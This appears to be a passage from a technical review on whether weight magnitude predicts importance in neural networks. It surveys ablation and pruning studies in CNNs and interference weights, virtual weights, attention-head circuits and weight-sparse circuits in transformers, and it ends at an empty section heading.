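Altering the largest tenth of the weights reduced accuracy more than altering a random tenth in all 16 combinations of ResNet, dataset and operation. This is the paper's best evidence that weight size predicts effects on accuracy. Because the test altered weights in groups, the noise of single-weight removal matters much less, but the test can't show which weights within the tenth are responsible.

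The last two rows of the table exaggerate the result. Multiplying by 1.5 changes a weight of 1 by 0.5 and a weight of 0.01 by 0.005. If a network's weights were normally distributed around zero, the largest tenth by magnitude would hold 44% of the sum of squared weights and the smallest tenth about 0.05%. The same factor would then change a typical weight in the largest tenth 29 times as much as one in the smallest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat addition and subtraction as the fairer tests.

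The addition test also has problems, because Chen and colleagues ranked the weights of all layers together and typical weight sizes vary between layers. A random tenth of the weights includes about a tenth of each layer, but the heaviest tenth may include most of the weights in a few layers. Adding a constant to most of a unit's incoming weights shifts its input much more than adding it to a tenth of them, so part of the gap between 45.18 and 6.33 may reflect which layers hold the heavy weights.

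The additive test doesn't measure the importance of small weights, because adding a constant to them in effect creates new connections. For example, adding 0.04, one of the values the researchers used, turns a weight of 0.001 into 0.041. For ResNet-50 on Mini-ImageNet, adding a constant to the lightest tenth lowered accuracy by 8.91, about twice the random baseline of 4.25. This shows that the network is sensitive to new connections in those places, but not that it was using the original tiny weights.

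The colour scales of the plots top out at about 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.35 to 0.4 for Mini-ImageNet, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the accuracy the networks can reach on each dataset. Their table reports a drop of 72.36 percentage points for ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, which is impossible for a network with 40% accuracy. The values are probably percentages of the original accuracy, in which case the comparison with the random tenth would still hold. In another row, three neighbouring tenths have exactly the same value, 21.37, and the next has 0.47, which is probably a copying error. Chen and colleagues give no variance estimates for any of the experiments, so small gaps between a tenth and the random baseline mean little.

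### Removing a tenth and retraining

In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set one tenth of the weights to zero, held them there, and trained the rest of the network for another 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Networks that lost any of the nine lighter tenths recovered their accuracy, and some ended up more accurate than before, but networks that lost the heaviest tenth did not recover. The researchers then split that tenth into finer bands and found that, in both ResNets, the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band near the top 0.1% of weights. The networks recovered almost fully from losing any other band.

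It is unclear how much accuracy the networks lost. According to the abstract, accuracy was 10% to 20% below the baseline after the heaviest tenth was removed. According to the main text, both ResNets fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level and about 70 points below what their plots suggest for the intact networks. The abstract's figure may describe LeNet, whose accuracy dropped markedly but stayed above chance.

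Batch normalisation might explain the narrow band, although the researchers don't discuss it. ResNets multiply every channel by the learned number γ described earlier. These multipliers normally start at 1, far above a typical kernel weight, so they would come near the top of any ranking that included them. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its weights, and a ResNet-50 has 26,560, about 0.1%. If all of them were stuck at zero, each channel would have the same value for every image, and retraining could not lift the network above guessing. LeNet-5 in its usual form has no batch normalisation, which would fit its milder damage. But the equations in the paper cover only the weights inside filters, so this explanation is a guess that needs checking against the code.

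Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that removing the largest weights takes away much of the network's capacity to learn. But every tenth contains the same number of weights, and the other nine were replaceable, so a shortage of weights can't be the whole reason.

### Removing whole units

Removing a unit is closer to what a circuit researcher would test, because it silences a complete channel. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a very small network to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. It labelled 94.64% of the test images correctly. They then removed each unit in the first hidden layer separately. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing one of four that hardly mattered lowered it by 1.4 points. Removing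 another unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

They then looked for a property of the weights that would predict these drops without running the network. The property they report is how much a unit's incoming weights changed during training. They compared each unit's weights before and after training with the Mann–Whitney test, which gives a low p-value when two sets of numbers are unlikely to come from the same distribution. Units with lower p-values tended to cause larger drops, and the pattern held across 400 units from 20 more networks. The four units that hardly mattered showed no significant change in their weight distributions.

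The Mann–Whitney test mainly detects whether a unit's trained weights tend to be higher or lower than its starting weights, which is different from measuring their size. If training doubled every weight of a unit whose weights were balanced around zero, the unit's L1 norm would double, but the test would find almost no change. Images of digits have blank margins, and a weight from a pixel that is always 0 receives no gradient, so it keeps its random starting value unless training includes weight decay. This weight adds to the unit's norm but has no effect on its output for any image. A comparison with the starting weights can discount it.

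In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. For AlexNet trained on Places, they compared the loss of accuracy with several properties of each unit: the L1 norm of its weights, how selectively it responds to one class, how closely its activity follows the network's prediction of a class, and how well it matches a concept such as "bed" that people had labelled in images. Only a larger L1 norm was associated with a larger drop in overall accuracy. Removing more selective units tended to cause smaller drops.

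Overall accuracy reflected little of what individual units did. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered the network's accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. No single unit's removal from the same layer lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units, removal lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. The largest such drop was 50 points.

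If the network was unsure about many images, the largest drop in accuracy among the 365 classes will look big even when the removed unit is unimportant. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed random directions (weighted combinations of the layer's units) as a control. Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, so single units are specialised to some extent.

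The L1 norm also correlated with the drop in accuracy on each unit's worst-affected class, although selectivity and the match with the network's class predictions correlated with it particularly strongly. Weight size was therefore informative about importance here, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be why it works well for compressing networks. But it can't show which class a unit matters for. Someone who wants the circuit of a later "bedroom" unit would need to find the bed unit, and a ranking by effect on overall accuracy would place it among hundreds of others with tiny effects.

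This result is limited evidence about circuits because the norm covers the weights into a unit, whereas a circuit researcher ranks the weights from that unit to one later unit. The AlexNet in this comparison also had no batch normalisation, so the result doesn't address the objection by Ye and colleagues that batch normalisation makes the norm of a filter's incoming weights arbitrary.

Loss is a finer measure than accuracy because it also reflects changes in the network's confidence. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used changes in loss to rank the 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16, after adapting the network to recognise 200 species of birds. They removed each map separately, recorded the change in loss, and compared the resulting ranking with several scores that take less computation. A score that multiplies activation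 by gradient matched the measured ranking best, ahead of one based on the L2 norm of the map's weights. Hamblin and colleagues' tests on circuits gave the same order among scores for whole units.

### Removing the filters with the smallest norms

Engineers who want faster networks have tested weight size more often than anyone else, because filters with small norms are obvious candidates for removal. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) rank the filters in each layer by L1 norm and delete the lowest, along with their activation maps and the kernels in the next layer that process those maps. They argue that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations.

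"Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets" tested this on VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 by removing the filters with the smallest weight norms, those with the largest, or a random choice. Removing the smallest did less damage than a random choice in most layers, and in every layer when 90% of the filters were removed. Removing the largest lowered accuracy quickly. The networks appear not to have been retrained before this comparison, so it is evidence about the trained network. The network had batch normalisation, so the architecture did not require the norms to be informative, but in this case they were informative after training.

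Li and colleagues found that networks kept their accuracy when the smallest filters were removed from layers whose filter norms varied widely, but were sensitive to removal from layers with similar norms. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a weight ranking works best when weights differ more across channels than activations do. Another possible explanation is that a layer with many near-zero filters has more filters than it needs. The L1 and L2 norms performed about equally, though L1 did slightly better in one layer.

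In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) found much less benefit from ranking by norm. They used VGG-16 on ImageNet, a harder task, and measured accuracy immediately after each removal. Removing the filters with the smallest L1 norm did less damage than random removal only in the first four layers. In the later layers, random removal was no worse than any of the six scores they tried. The pruning procedure also differed between the two studies. Li and colleagues removed filters from one layer of an otherwise intact network, while Mittal and colleagues started from the last convolutional layer and retrained briefly after pruning each one. By the time they reached an early layer, the network had already adapted to losing filters in the later ones.

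Both experiments score a filter by its incoming weights and test its combined effect on all later units. Suppose two filters have equal norms, but the unit under study has a large kernel for one and a near-zero kernel for the other. Filter pruning would give both filters the same score. A researcher identifying this unit's circuit should keep only the first, and can tell which one that is from the kernels in the next layer.

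### What recovery after retraining can show

Most published comparisons of pruning methods report accuracy after retraining, when the advantage of ranking by norm nearly disappears. Mittal and colleagues removed a quarter, half or three quarters of the filters from each layer they pruned, then retrained the networks on a tenth of the ImageNet training data. Before pruning, VGG-16 had an accuracy of 69% and ResNet-50 had 74.5%.

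| Network and selection | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| VGG-16, smallest L1 norm | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 (16 layers pruned), random | 72.2% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 (16 layers pruned), smallest L1 norm | 71.4% | 67.7% | 61.0% |

In VGG-16, the L1 norm was the only one of the six scores that beat random removal at all three levels, and only by about two points. With the whole training set and half the filters removed, the gap shrank to 0.6 points (67.6% against 67.0%). In ResNet-50, random removal did slightly better. Mittal and colleagues conclude that pruned networks perform well because deep networks can recover from losing filters, whichever ones are removed.

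Results like these don't show that weight size is no better than chance at finding the important parts of a network, because retraining changes the network that the ranking described. For example, a unit might have three input channels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The third channel is an exact copy of the first, and the second is unrelated to both. Removing the first channel typically changes the unit's input by 1, removing the second changes it by 0.5, and removing the third changes nothing, so the weight ranking is exactly right. If we remove the first channel and retrain, the weight on its copy can grow from 0 to 1 and undo the damage. If we remove the second, no other channel can replace it. After retraining, the first channel therefore looks dispensable and the second essential, although the unit depended more on the first before pruning.

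Hamblin and colleagues define a circuit so that every remaining weight must keep its trained value, which rules out retraining. Retraining tests whether the remaining parts can learn the task again. Li and colleagues provide a rough check of how much the kept weights help with this. Their pruned VGG-16, with 64% fewer parameters, had an error of 6.60% on CIFAR-10 after retraining. A network of the same reduced shape, trained from random weights, had an error of 6.88%, so almost all of the accuracy could be reached without the original weights. The kept weights helped more in a ResNet-56, where the error was 6.94% with them and 8.69% when training started from random weights.

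Networks can recover through retraining after losing many arbitrarily chosen filters. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from a layer of VGG-19, choosing a different quarter in each of five copies of the network. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses. In one of the two layers they tried, accuracy then varied by up to 30 points between copies. One epoch of retraining brought the copies within a point of the original network's accuracy. Further rounds of random removal and retraining left only about a fifth of the layer's filters, and the network still came within four points of its original accuracy.

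Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested the link between damage and recovery on a much larger scale. They trained about 37,000 models, most of them with a random half of the filters removed from each layer. They recorded the loss immediately after removal and the performance after retraining, then calculated Kendall's correlation between the two. They set a low bar in advance for a useful relationship, a correlation above 0.2 in the expected direction with a p-value under 5%. For networks the size of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 or larger, the correlations were negligible. Further tests suggest that task difficulty is a main reason, since the relationship held better in the small networks and simple problems of the 1980s.

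Feng and colleagues measured the damage from removing filters directly instead of estimating it from weights, so their result applies to any score. Even a score that ranked every set of filters exactly by its effect on the trained network would be a poor guide to accuracy after retraining. Weight size may therefore do no better than random selection on that test even if it predicts the effect of removal, and it may do better only because the remaining filters are easier to retrain. The figure to look for in a pruning paper is the accuracy immediately after removal.

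## Tests in language models

Most pairs of components in a transformer have no weight between them that a researcher could inspect like a kernel. Attention heads and MLPs in different layers affect each other only through a shared running total called the residual stream.

To get a single number for such a connection, researchers multiply the weights that write to the stream by the weights that read from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the product a virtual weight. If the earlier component adds its activation times a vector $d$ to the stream, and the later component reads the stream along a vector $e$, the virtual weight is

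$$V=\sum_k e_k d_k,$$

where $k$ runs over the dimensions of the stream. The expanded weights of InceptionV1 are a similar product, but they leave out a ReLU and are therefore approximate. The stream only adds, so a virtual weight describes the direct connection exactly, even between components many layers apart. Layer normalisation complicates this, because it rescales the stream by a number that differs from word to word.

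The sizes of individual weights that read from the residual stream aren't meaningful on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If a neuron reads a two-dimensional stream along (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation makes it read along (0.71, 0.71), so its two input weights now rank equally although the network computes the same function. The virtual weight between two neurons stays the same because the output vector of one and the input vector of the other rotate together.

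### How a narrow stream causes interference

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are components using it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. The virtual weight between two components is zero only if the direction one writes to is orthogonal to the direction the other reads from, and a 256-dimensional stream can fit at most 256 mutually orthogonal directions. Any others must overlap, which gives unrelated components nonzero virtual weights.

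For example, suppose a two-dimensional stream carries three features, and each feature should reach only its own output. The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart. If each output reads along its own feature's direction, a feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the others. When only one feature is active, the −0.5 weights push the other outputs below zero, and a ReLU at each output returns them to the correct value of zero. When two features are active together, their outputs are 0.5 instead of 1, but this error raises the loss very little if the features rarely occur together.

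Now suppose the third feature's connection should have a strength of only 0.3, so the third output reads along that feature's direction scaled by 0.3. The third feature's weights to the three outputs are then −0.5, −0.5 and 0.3. A ranking by magnitude puts the two −0.5 weights, which are by-products of the narrow stream, above the only connection the network needs.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these by-products interference weights and reproduce them in small trained networks of the form

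$$h=W_{\text{down}}x,\qquad y'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}h+b),$$

where the virtual weights are the entries of $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. In their simplest network, 100 features pass through 20 dimensions and each output should copy its own input. They trained it twice from different random starts. The intended weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

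Size still separated the intended weights from the interference weights fairly well in that network. Olah, Turner and Conerly had seen more overlap in a real language model, so they designed a harder case in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the network must learn connections of many different strengths. The two kinds of weight overlapped heavily in size in this network, so no threshold could separate them.

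Another version has two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occur together. The weights between the groups varied more than the weights within each group, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because the weights between the groups can't affect the loss, so training doesn't push them to shrink. The researchers call all these results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

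### A transformer expanded into virtual weights

A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a transformer trained on real text. They define an interference weight as a connection through the stream that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Like the toy model, the study comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

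The transformer has one layer and about 2.9 million parameters, with four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalisation, so every virtual weight is exact. It reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 4,096) and predicts the next one. It was trained on about 98 million tokens of English and computer code.

The MLP's neurons are polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder uses a larger set of features (4,096 here), few of which are active at once. They added the transcoder's prediction errors back so that the expanded model gives the same output as the original. They then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The sizes below follow from the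 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions).

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Score of a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position | Feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Score of a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Earlier token or position, through one of four heads | Score of a possible next token | 83.9 million |
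| Earlier token or position, through one of four heads | Feature | 83.9 million |
| Pair of tokens or positions | Strength of a head's attention | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters, so training can't set them independently. For example, the 21 million weights in the first row come from two matrices with about 2.1 million learned numbers in total.

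### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, whether or not the predictions improve. The model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities $p$. Let $a$ be the vector of amounts that the weight adds to the logits. Its effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

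where the variance is taken across tokens, each weighted by its probability. If a weight adds the same amount to every logit, the variance is 0, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. The formula estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the outputs with and without the weight.

For a weight $w$ that feeds the logit of a single token $j$ from a source with activation $s$, the formula becomes

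$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

This is the square of the weight times a factor that depends on the data, like the $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$ derived earlier for a unit's input channels. Here the factor is $p_j(1-p_j)$, which is tiny when the rest of the model already gives the token a probability near zero. Suppose one token has a weight of 3 to a continuation with probability 0.00001 and a weight of 1 to a continuation with probability 0.1. The products are $9\times0.00001=0.00009$ and $1\times0.09=0.09$, so the smaller weight has 1,000 times the effect.

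Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if the weight helps and negative if it does harm. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in units called nats. For a weight that feeds logit $j$, helpfulness is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big],$$

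where $t$ is the correct token and the last factor is 1 when $j=t$ and 0 otherwise. If token $j$ is never correct after a given source, the second term disappears. The first is negative whenever $sw$ is positive, so a positive weight to that token does harm every time its source is active.

Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes far more compute. A single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the sign of its average effect becomes clear only after very many tokens. Turner and colleagues therefore computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. They computed helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, using up to a billion tokens or the whole training set.

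### Scores based on coactivation

Before this study, researchers at Anthropic had corrected virtual weights with statistics on which features are active together. Turner and colleagues treat two of these scores as proxies for effectiveness. With $a_i$ for the activation of the source feature and $a_j$ for that of the target, they are

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij}=V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}_{a_j>0}\big],\qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_ia_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

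Expected residual attribution is the average amount the source contributes while the target is active. A second measure gives more weight to moments when the target is strongly active.

Suppose a target is active on 1% of tokens. Source A has a virtual weight of 4 to the target but is never active at the same time. Source B has a virtual weight of 0.5 and is always active at strength 2 when the target is. Source A scores 0 on both measures, while source B scores $0.5\times0.01\times2=0.01$ on the first and $0.5\times2=1$ on the second. Both measures therefore rank source B higher, even though its virtual weight is smaller.

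Both scores miss inhibition that keeps the target off whenever the source is active. For example, if a source contributes −5 to a target whose other inputs add up to 3, the target stays off. If this happens every time the source is active, the two never coactivate and the score is 0. For weights into features, the effectiveness calculation removes the weight and reapplies the feature's threshold, so it detects the activation that the source suppressed. Like single ablation, it still misses cases where each of two inhibitors is strong enough on its own to keep the target off. Apart from such cases, Turner and colleagues found that effectiveness and a version of expected attribution gave quite similar values, and they don't expect refining the score further to help much.

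### Four cases from the one-layer model

The transformer can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The transformer still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

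Within the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions". "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so by the formula above this weight can only do harm. The harm is small because the other paths leave "utions" with almost no probability. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. The other top entries are also plausible capitalised continuations.

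Weight size does so badly here because the weights vary much less than effectiveness does. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, so weight size can account for a factor of roughly nine in effectiveness between them, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Most of that difference must come from how probable each continuation is. According to the earlier derivation, a weight ranking fails when weights differ little and activity differs enormously, as they do here.

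Weight magnitude predicts importance well for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights go to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large weights are also quite effective, and sorting by effectiveness instead of magnitude gives nearly the same list. This fits the common practice of inferring what a feature does from its virtual weights to the output.

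For a feature that responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, the largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the most effective ones.

A feature for newlines shows how weights can mislead about a unit's inputs. It is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in the repeated declarations common in languages such as Java. But its largest positive direct-path weights come from positions in the text, and the newline token's weight is among the weak positive ones. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the feature detects a position in the text.

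Positions also reach this feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. A line fitted to one input against the other has a slope of −0.993 and accounts for 91% of the variance, so their sum varies only about a third as much as either input alone. The sum never supplies more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to activate. The two inputs are an example, in a trained model, of the pair of opposed channels in the earlier derivation.

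The feature depends on attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights, so they need more of it to reach the activation threshold. Only newlines regularly reach it. Effectiveness and helpfulness both rank the newline and other whitespace weights at the top. Ranking excitatory and inhibitory weights separately would also put the other whitespace tokens at the top of the inhibitory list, because they have the feature's strongest negative weights, but the excitatory list would still be misleading.

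### Helpful and harmful weights at every size

To check whether these cases were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every weight size, and effectiveness separated them better than size did. The least effective weights barely affected the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking by size gave a similar gap in only some families.

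In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, nearly 40% had a negative one, and about 13% had no effect. Many of these values are too close to zero to be sure of the sign. The total harm is also small, since the negative values add up to only about 8% of the positive ones. Interference weights are therefore a larger problem for interpreting the weights than for the model's accuracy.

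The researchers then removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to compute the scores.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

The model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give 8.32, so removing 85% of the weights loses 1.4% of the improvement over guessing. Removing weights by size instead did much worse at every fraction kept. It also did worse within each family of weights, except for the negative weights from features to output scores.

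The 50 million weights kept are still far too many for a person to read, and are 17 times the transformer's original parameter count. When Turner and colleagues cut the expanded model to about the original number, its predictions became much worse. They don't think a better score would help much, because so many of the weights are helpful. From the random sample, they estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. They think the problem is the choice of components, and that dividing up the model differently might require far fewer connections.

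### What carries over to larger models

The "utions" weight is good evidence that interference is real. It connects a token to an output score, and both have a fixed meaning, so an imperfect transcoder can't have caused it. Interference occurs because there are more connections than the residual stream has room for. This shortage of room also exists in large models and is probably more severe there.

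The one-layer model can't show how often the largest weights are misleading in a large model. Its residual stream is narrow, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the interference. Most larger models have layer normalisation, which makes virtual weights inexact. In a deep model, a virtual weight also measures only the direct connection, which indirect routes can cancel, as in the earlier example of two neurons.

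These measurements are also hard to repeat at scale, because ten million features would have up to 100 trillion pairs, and measuring helpfulness requires finding the effect of removing each connection. Turner and colleagues mention only indirect evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. Many of its virtual weights join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This suggests interference, but a rare input might still use such a connection, and a strong negative weight could be preventing the two features from being active together.

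As a compromise, Olah, Turner and Conerly suggest measuring the true effect of a small number of weights in a large model and using the results to check scores that take less compute. They tried this kind of check in their toy model, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They tested weight size, expected attribution, target-weighted expected attribution and how often the connection was used. The results looked much more promising when they measured the share of the total benefit that the chosen weights provided, instead of the share of real weights found, since missing a weak connection matters little.

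### Pruned heads and patched heads

The evidence from larger language models is for whole attention heads. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a low-compute pruning score finds the same heads as compute-intensive path patching. Path patching starts from the model's output and tests every head by replacing its signal along one path with its signal on a corrupted prompt. In the name-completion task, the corrupted prompt mentions John and Mary, but Alex gives the drink. Heads with a large effect become the next targets, and the search continues backwards through the layers.

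The pruning score is FLAP, the earlier score that combines weights with activations. Andersen and colleagues also designed a contrastive version, which multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between the activations on the two prompts:

$$|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_{\text{clean}}-X_{\text{corrupted}}\|_2.$$

Patching also depends on the difference in activation between the two prompts, as in Khemais's theorem, but it measures the effect on later components, which the score does not include. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead scores each prompt separately and then subtracts the scores. The two methods can give different results. If an activation is 3 on one prompt and −3 on the other, the difference is 6, but the separate scores are equal, so subtracting them gives 0.

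The table gives results on five tasks for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The researchers set the size of each pruned circuit by looking for points where performance dropped sharply. The counts of shared heads come from the percentages they report, and the brackets show how many heads a random choice of the same size would share.

| Task | Heads found by patching | Kept by FLAP | Shared with patching | Kept by contrastive FLAP | Shared with patching |
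|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 21 | 49 | 17 (7.1) | 22 | 16 (3.2) |
| Later year | 8 | 16 | 3 (0.9) | 31 | 7 (1.7) |
| Pronoun for a name | 5 | 35 | 3 (1.2) | 29 | 4 (1.0) |
| Repeated name | 22 | 9 | 3 (1.4) | 45 | 20 (6.9) |
| Python documentation | 46 | 23 | 17 (7.3) | 52 | 33 (16.6) |

The figure of 17 for FLAP on the Python task is doubtful because the reported percentage repeats the performance figure and doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads. Both scores do better than chance, and the contrastive one finds 80 of the 102 patched heads. It also keeps many heads that patching doesn't select, including 25 of the 29 it keeps on the pronoun task. Missing a few heads can matter a lot. On the year task, the 16 heads that FLAP kept restored only 8% of the model's preference for the right answer.

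When Andersen and colleagues instead enlarged each pruned circuit until it performed as well as the patched one, both scores recovered about 86% of the patched heads on average, but FLAP needed 55% of the model's heads and the contrastive version 32%. Randomly chosen circuits of those sizes would recover 55% and 32% of the patched heads, so the contrastive score is more informative.

FLAP tends to drop heads that respond only to a particular pattern, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. The contrastive score keeps these, but it can drop necessary heads that behave the same way on both prompts, such as those that always attend to the previous token. The researchers therefore merge the two selections and run path patching only on the merged set, so a head that pruning removes can't return at the patching stage. The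 merged set contained 26% to 44% of all heads across four models with up to 7 billion parameters, which reduced the compute by 60% to 93%. On average, the final circuits contained about 64% of the heads that full patching finds, and about 72% of the heads in the final circuits were also in the full patching circuit.

These results provide little evidence about weight size alone, since both scores include activations and the study has no score that uses only weights. The patched circuits are also an uncertain standard. On GPT-2 small, Andersen and colleagues compared their automatic patching with circuits that researchers had built by hand with the same technique. Over the five tasks, the automatic circuits contained 59 of the 67 heads in the manual ones, but also 33 others. The outcome also depends on two thresholds. On name completion, automatic patching returned from 13 to 115 heads across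 the settings they tried.

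## Weight-sparse networks and decomposed weights

In an ordinary transformer, almost every pair of components has a nonzero virtual weight, and many of these are interference weights. Researchers have tried two ways to make the weights easier to read. One is to train a network in which most weights are exactly zero, leaving few connections. The other is to split a trained network's weight matrices into simpler pieces, without changing the network itself, and use ablation to decide which pieces matter.

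### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights kept is the same in every matrix and falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it one of the largest in its matrix.

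They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. A node in these circuits is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or one dimension of the residual stream as a layer reads or writes it. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

The researchers search for circuits without using weight magnitude. They give every node a number between −1 and 1 and keep the nodes whose number is positive. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to reduce both the task error and the count of nodes kept. The researchers mean-ablate the removed nodes, replacing each activation with its average over the training data. They look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right token.

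At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is the error on the general training data, so the two models were about equally capable. Part of this gap arises because the researchers measure size mainly by the number of edges. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons and ten channels that they could read. In a dense model, every neuron reads every channel, which gives 100 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model reads two channels, the circuit has 20 edges and the same number of nodes.

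Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task dropped severely.

### The circuit for quotation marks

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

1. The first MLP layer contains two relevant neurons. One is positive on any opening quotation mark, so it detects that there is a quote. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records which kind.
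2. A head in a later attention layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, which determines where the head attends, and the second neuron's signal as its value, which determines what the head copies. The last token in the string attends to the opening mark and copies its type, and the model predicts the matching mark.

In a made-up example, the attention score is 5 on the opening quotation mark and 0 on nine other tokens. The head then puts about 94% of its attention on the mark. If the value there is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the head's output is about 1.9 or −1.9, and the sign of the output determines the prediction.

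The last token's query, which helps determine which tokens it attends to, appears to be the same on every input. To check this, Gao and colleagues held the query constant over the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel together have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. A person can inspect 41 edges, so the researchers hope that someone could find such a circuit from the weights alone. Their other examples are less encouraging. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested uses six channels with 283 edges, and the researchers think it would be hard to trace without data from the task.

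### Zero weights and large weights

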